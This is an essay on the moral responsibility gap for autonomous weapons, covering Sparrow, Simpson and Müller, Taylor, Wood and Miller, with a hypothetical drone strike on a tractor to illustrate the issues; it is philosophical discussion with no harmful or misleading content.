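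Even if the revulsion lasts, it has to be weighed against the lives that such weapons might save. If an autonomous weapon would save many civilians in a just war, Sparrow would have to say that a conventional form of respect for the enemy matters more than saving them. That is hard to accept, particularly as the civilians have a claim to respect too. His argument is stronger where the weapons would save few civilians, as in submarine warfare, but those are also the settings where he expects them to be most reliable.

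### Talks, interviews and the blog

The Centre's old list of events, *All activities and events*, has 17 entries from 2014 to 2018. They include talks on espionage, secession and the ethics of war in ancient Egypt, but no entry has drones, AI or autonomous weapons in its title. One entry is for the Nordic War Network, a group of scholars in Northern Europe. The programme for the network's first meeting included a talk on robot soldiers.

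Stockholm University announced that meeting for Friday 24 April at a hotel in Stockholm and asked anyone who wanted to attend to email Frowe. The year was apparently 2015, because the network was on the Centre's list in October 2014 and 24 April next fell on a Friday in 2015. Þorbjörn Kristjansson of Aarhus gave a talk there, "Changing the game", on the effect of highly intelligent robot soldiers on *jus ad bellum*, the principles that determine when it is right to go to war.

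This was an unusual angle, because most of the ethical debate is about what autonomous weapons do once a war has begun. Six years later, Phillips (2021) wrote in *The Automation of Authority* that philosophers had still paid less attention to how these weapons might start a war. Phillips asks whether machines that began hostilities without human oversight could meet the existing requirements for going to war. Sparrow's worry that governments will fight more readily when their soldiers are safe also concerns the decision to go to war, though he notes that it applies to piloted drones as well. Kristjansson's title would cover both problems.

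Frowe took part in a public panel discussion, *Philosophy and the Future of Warfare*. The University of Oxford posted a recording of just over an hour in December 2016. The panel was to discuss whether a war can be moral, whether it can be right to kill innocent people, and how drones, remote-control weapons and autonomous weapons change warfare. The other speakers were James Pattison, who had written for the Centre's blog, and Alex Leveringhaus of the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. Leveringhaus was the specialist on the technology, with research on computer-based targeting and the rights of combatants.

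Her interview with Rhodes, from around 2019 or 2020, helps to explain why she has left military AI to others. She said she thought of herself as working less on war itself than on general problems that war exemplifies, such as when people may kill and whom they must save. She complained that just war theorists mostly read one another, and said they should learn more from specialists in causation, responsibility and decisions under uncertainty. Someone with that outlook could write about autonomous weapons, but would probably treat them as an example of a more general problem.

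There is no sign of a talk or public statement on military AI by Frowe or Jonas Haeg in 2025 or 2026, or of a post on Public Ethics about drones, autonomous weapons or AI targeting. However, the record is incomplete. The blog may contain older posts on these subjects, and the latest conference listed on Frowe's *Past events* page on PhilPeople took place in June 2023.

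## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

Within the Centre's department, Isaac Taylor has worked most directly on autonomous weapons, asking whether anyone can be held responsible for what such a weapon does. Taylor completed a doctorate in politics at Oxford in 2015. From 2019 to 2020, Taylor was a research fellow in the defence and security programme of the Alan Turing Institute in London, working with British public bodies on the ethics of new military technology. Taylor joined Stockholm University in 2020 and has been Reader in practical philosophy since 2025.

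Taylor's CV and university profile list no post at the Centre, and the CV's selection of talks includes none there. Taylor's recorded ties are those of a colleague. Taylor has convened the department's seminar in practical philosophy, Frowe's field, since 2022, and was the internal reviewer of a 2024 doctoral thesis on self-defence. Taylor also works on just war theory, and has written a book on counterterrorism and, with Elisabeth Forster, articles on subjects such as how just wars should end.

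### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

Taylor's papers on autonomous weapons take up a problem from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which preceded his argument from respect by nine years. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows what it is doing and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument goes roughly like this:

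1. We may fight only in ways that let us justly hold someone responsible for the people we kill. We owe our enemies at least that much respect, and we owe their relatives an answer about who killed them and why. Without it, nobody could prosecute war crimes either.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmers. They may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control, and parents do not answer for what their children do after leaving home.
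3. We cannot fairly blame the commander. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and answers for it. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine what it does.
4. We cannot blame the machine. Blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires something that can suffer in a way we would take seriously.
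5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's first premise allows for accidents in war for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. On the fourth premise, he doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in the right way. If they could, they would count as persons, and sending them to war would no longer spare anyone.

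Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. An army could decide to hold the commanding officer responsible, but he thinks this would be unfair to the officer, who might go to prison for something outside their control.

Sparrow agrees that making a person approve every strike would solve the problem for a while, but he expects armies to give this up because air combat is becoming too fast for people and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. He also thinks that approval may not be enough, because if a pilot fires on an aircraft because an AI system has wrongly labelled it as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

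Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that makes its own choices but is not responsible for them. He concedes that the weapons of 2007 were not like this and could be treated like artillery. His example is also unusual, since the machine recognises a surrender and kills anyway. A wrongful strike is more likely to happen because the software mistakes a civilian for a fighter. In that case it is less clear that the machine has made a choice that removes responsibility from the people who sent it.

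### Simpson and Müller on fair risks

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They think Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. It is at least negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it, or to deploy a robot that is not competent. The blame will usually fall on senior officers and politicians.

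This seems right when people could have foreseen that the robot would fail. But a robot might pass every reasonable test and still kill a civilian, and Simpson and Müller agree that there may then be nobody to blame. They compare this to a bridge that collapses after rainfall so heavy that it comes once in 300 years. The engineers built the bridge to a sensible standard, and a stronger one would have taken money needed elsewhere, so the deaths are nobody's fault. For robots, public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the permitted uses. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Nobody would be to blame if everyone did their part and the robots still killed civilians at a rate the standard allowed, say one for every 100 combatants.

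Whether such a standard is acceptable depends on whether it distributes risk fairly. The country with the robots protects its own soldiers, while the other side's civilians face a new danger that they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller answer with an example about 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. The possible policies are:

| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
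|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people's risk falls to 1 in 19 million, but 1 million people's rises to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | Half the people face no risk, and the other half's falls to 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but sacrifices some people's safety for everyone else's. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think killer robots could be like G, with the soldiers who stay at home in the first half and the enemy's civilians in the second half. They therefore require that the civilians face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows. They want governments to regulate killer robots rather than ban them.

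The comparison with an all-human army assumes that the war would happen anyway. Simpson and Müller take seriously the worry that robots would make war more likely, but do not resolve it.

They also leave open who is liable to be killed. They use the ordinary distinction between combatants and civilians, cite Frowe among the philosophers who draw the line elsewhere, and say that readers can easily adjust the argument. On Frowe's view the adjustment would be large, because the risk to soldiers justly defending their country would also have to count. An aggressor's robots might spare more civilians than human troops would and still fail the first condition, because they killed the defenders more efficiently.

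### Taylor on the responsibility of groups

Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, accepts that individuals are sometimes, but not always, responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. For the remaining cases, Taylor turns to group agents, which are organisations structured so that they can form aims, act and perhaps bear responsibility themselves. The candidates are the group agents within the military-industrial complex (the network of armed forces, governments and arms companies) and the complex as a whole. Holding them responsible might close the responsibility gap left when no individual is responsible, or at least reduce its bad effects. If so, using autonomous weapons would be permissible in more cases than the gap would otherwise allow.

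It is easier to see how a company can be blamed than how the whole complex can. A company has a board that can learn about a fault and withdraw the product. The complex has contracts and shared interests, but nobody makes decisions for it. If the complex cannot decide anything, it is hard to see how blaming it differs from blaming its members.

Taylor later became more sceptical about relying on group responsibility. Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022) announced Taylor's October talk "Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence", which became a paper of the same name in 2024. The paper covers high-stakes uses of AI in general. Taylor considers the claim that a group can be responsible even when no individual is, and tests it against philosophers' existing models of collective responsibility. Taylor concludes that these models will be of limited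 use in filling the gap, because some do not apply and others may apply but do not provide the kind of responsibility needed to remove the problems of having nobody responsible.

This view is much less optimistic about groups than the 2021 paper, which suggested that they might close the gap or reduce its harmful effects. The two papers do not flatly contradict each other, since the first raised this only as a possibility and the second still gives groups some role. But someone who accepted autonomous weapons because of the first paper should be less confident after reading the second.

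### An example: a strike on a tractor

Suppose an officer launches an autonomous drone to search a valley for enemy armoured vehicles. The villagers fled weeks ago, but eight have come back for the harvest, and the drone destroys their tractor and trailer. A company made the software, the defence ministry tested and bought the drone, and the officer followed the instructions.

If the company hid the fact that its software confused tractors with armoured vehicles, or the officer knew that the villagers were back, there is no gap in responsibility. The case is harder if no one person knew enough to see the danger. A tester at the company had seen a few errors with farm machinery, but they seemed too rare to matter. A clerk at the ministry had a report that people were returning to the valley, but had no reason to think that the drone would attack a tractor.

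We could still hold someone responsible under Taylor's earlier approach. If both facts had been inside the ministry, we could blame the ministry for being too badly organised to put them together. Here they were in different organisations, so only the military-industrial complex as a whole had both. Holding the complex responsible would therefore be useful, but it is difficult because the complex had no office whose job was to compare the two reports.

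The later paper suggests two doubts about collective responsibility. The company, the ministry and the army may never have decided anything together, in which case a model that requires a joint decision would not apply. Even if some model did apply, it might not give the villagers' families what they want. A court could fine the company and make the state pay compensation, which might make the next drone safer. But shareholders and taxpayers would pay, and no person would have to explain to the families why their relatives died. Holding groups responsible therefore seems to do more to prevent future deaths than to show the respect Sparrow thinks we owe the dead.

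In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), Patrick Taylor Smith of the US Naval Academy proposes assigning responsibilities across the whole system according to what is fair and effective, rather than who is directly to blame. A government could decide in advance that the ministry will compensate victims and the manufacturer will fix the fault. That would be a sensible arrangement, but it answers a different question from Sparrow's. It settles who should compensate victims and fix the fault after a strike, and someone could have those duties without having done anything wrong.

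### Wood's objection and Taylor's reply

Nathan Wood thinks philosophers overcomplicate this question. In a short reply to Taylor's 2024 paper, he argues that in almost all cases one or more people will be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows (Wood 2024). He finds Taylor's discussion philosophically rich but wants such discussions to reflect how armies really work. In the example, the officer chose to launch the drone, and someone more senior probably authorised it.

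Taylor replied the same year in the three-page *Responsibility for What?* (2024). The title points to a difficulty for Wood, whatever the details of Taylor's answer. The officer is responsible for launching the drone, but is not necessarily to blame for killing the villagers. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a properly tested drug is responsible for the prescription, but is not usually to blame if the patient has a rare reaction.

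Wood (2026) makes a fuller case that people can control a weapon even when they cannot intervene after launch, by limiting in advance where it operates and what it may attack. Wood compares this to a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. If the owner is wearing a thick sweater, the thermostat may cool the office so much that a visiting colleague with a medical condition becomes ill. The owner did not choose that temperature, but still controlled the thermostat and should have thought about the colleague. Wood calls such systems "will-extending" rather than "will-offloading".

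However, the thermostat's owner could easily have foreseen the problem, while the officer may not have been able to. Tight limits help because they leave fewer ways for a strike to go wrong, and an officer who did not check whether the valley was empty would be negligent. But tight limits do not help when a careful launch has an unforeseeable result.

Still, Wood may not need to explain every case. Sparrow allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. If Wood is right about almost all launches, autonomous weapons could satisfy Sparrow's first premise even if the strike on the tractor was nobody's fault. The disagreement would then be largely about how often such strikes happen, which would depend on the weapon and how large an area it was allowed to cover.

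### Miller on joint responsibility

Seumas Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia and at Oxford, also denies that there is a moral responsibility gap, but holds others responsible as well as the officer. *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025) is a policy note in a series linked to a commission on military AI that the Dutch government had set up. Miller argues that when a weapon does unjust harm, the politicians and commanders who deployed it are morally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Miller also holds that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the danger share the responsibility.

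Miller's idea of collective responsibility differs from the one in Taylor's 2021 paper. Miller attributes responsibility to individuals who act together, not to a group as a separate agent. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), Miller gives the example of a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb. Analysts confirm the report from drone footage, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. In Miller's view, each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

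This has the advantage that the families of people killed wrongly can blame particular people. But it does not easily cover the tester and the clerk in the tractor example, who each had one harmless-looking fact and perhaps no reason to look for the other. Miller would solve this by redesigning people's jobs. An army could make a particular officer responsible for checking the manufacturer's error reports against the latest intelligence before each launch. If that officer failed to check, the deaths would be partly the officer's fault. This would close the gap for later strikes, but not for the first one. Miller also suggests there may be grounds for making institutions themselves liable to regulatory or criminal penalties, though their liability would still depend on the joint responsibility of the people in them.

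Some of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. Miller says being responsible is not the same as deserving blame. Simpson and Müller similarly think a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect without having done anything wrong. Sparrow is looking for someone we could justly punish. So Miller could be right that someone is always responsible in his sense, even if Sparrow is right that sometimes nobody can justly be punished.

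Miller and Wood agree that someone is usually responsible, but they disagree about which weapons are acceptable. Wood would allow some weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Miller would prohibit them, mainly because machines cannot understand moral principles, and would allow a weapon that selects its own targets only if a person can override it. The policy note describes a warship under attack from more manned aircraft than people can aim at, with no civilians nearby. The weapon therefore selects targets and fires by itself, after a delay that gives the operator a chance to stop it. An operator who should have stopped it but did not is morally responsible.

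Miller finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. Sparrow had already given a reason, which is that the enemy can jam the communications link. An override may also give the operator less control than Miller hopes. During a mass attack, an operator might have only a few seconds to notice that one of the aircraft belongs to an ally. Blaming the operator for missing it would be much like blaming Sparrow's commander, since the army gave neither of them a fair chance to prevent the death.

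### Taylor's later work

Two of Taylor's papers from 2025 are about related problems, though neither has war in its title. "Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?" is about systems that can explain their outputs. Such a system might have shown the officer why the drone had classified the tractor as an armoured vehicle. The explanation would have helped to prevent the strike only if the officer had seen it in time to stop the drone. Otherwise it would mainly have helped investigators. The other paper, "Representative Robots", is about whether AI systems can act in our name, which matters for war because soldiers are usually thought to act in the name of their state.

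Taylor is also writing a book, *The Responsibility Gap: Maintaining Control in an AI Society*. Taylor's CV, whose latest entries are from 2025, lists it as a manuscript in progress and gives no publisher. Taylor gave a talk called "Bridging the Responsibility Gap" at the University of Göttingen in 2025, so Taylor's view may develop beyond the scepticism of the 2024 paper.
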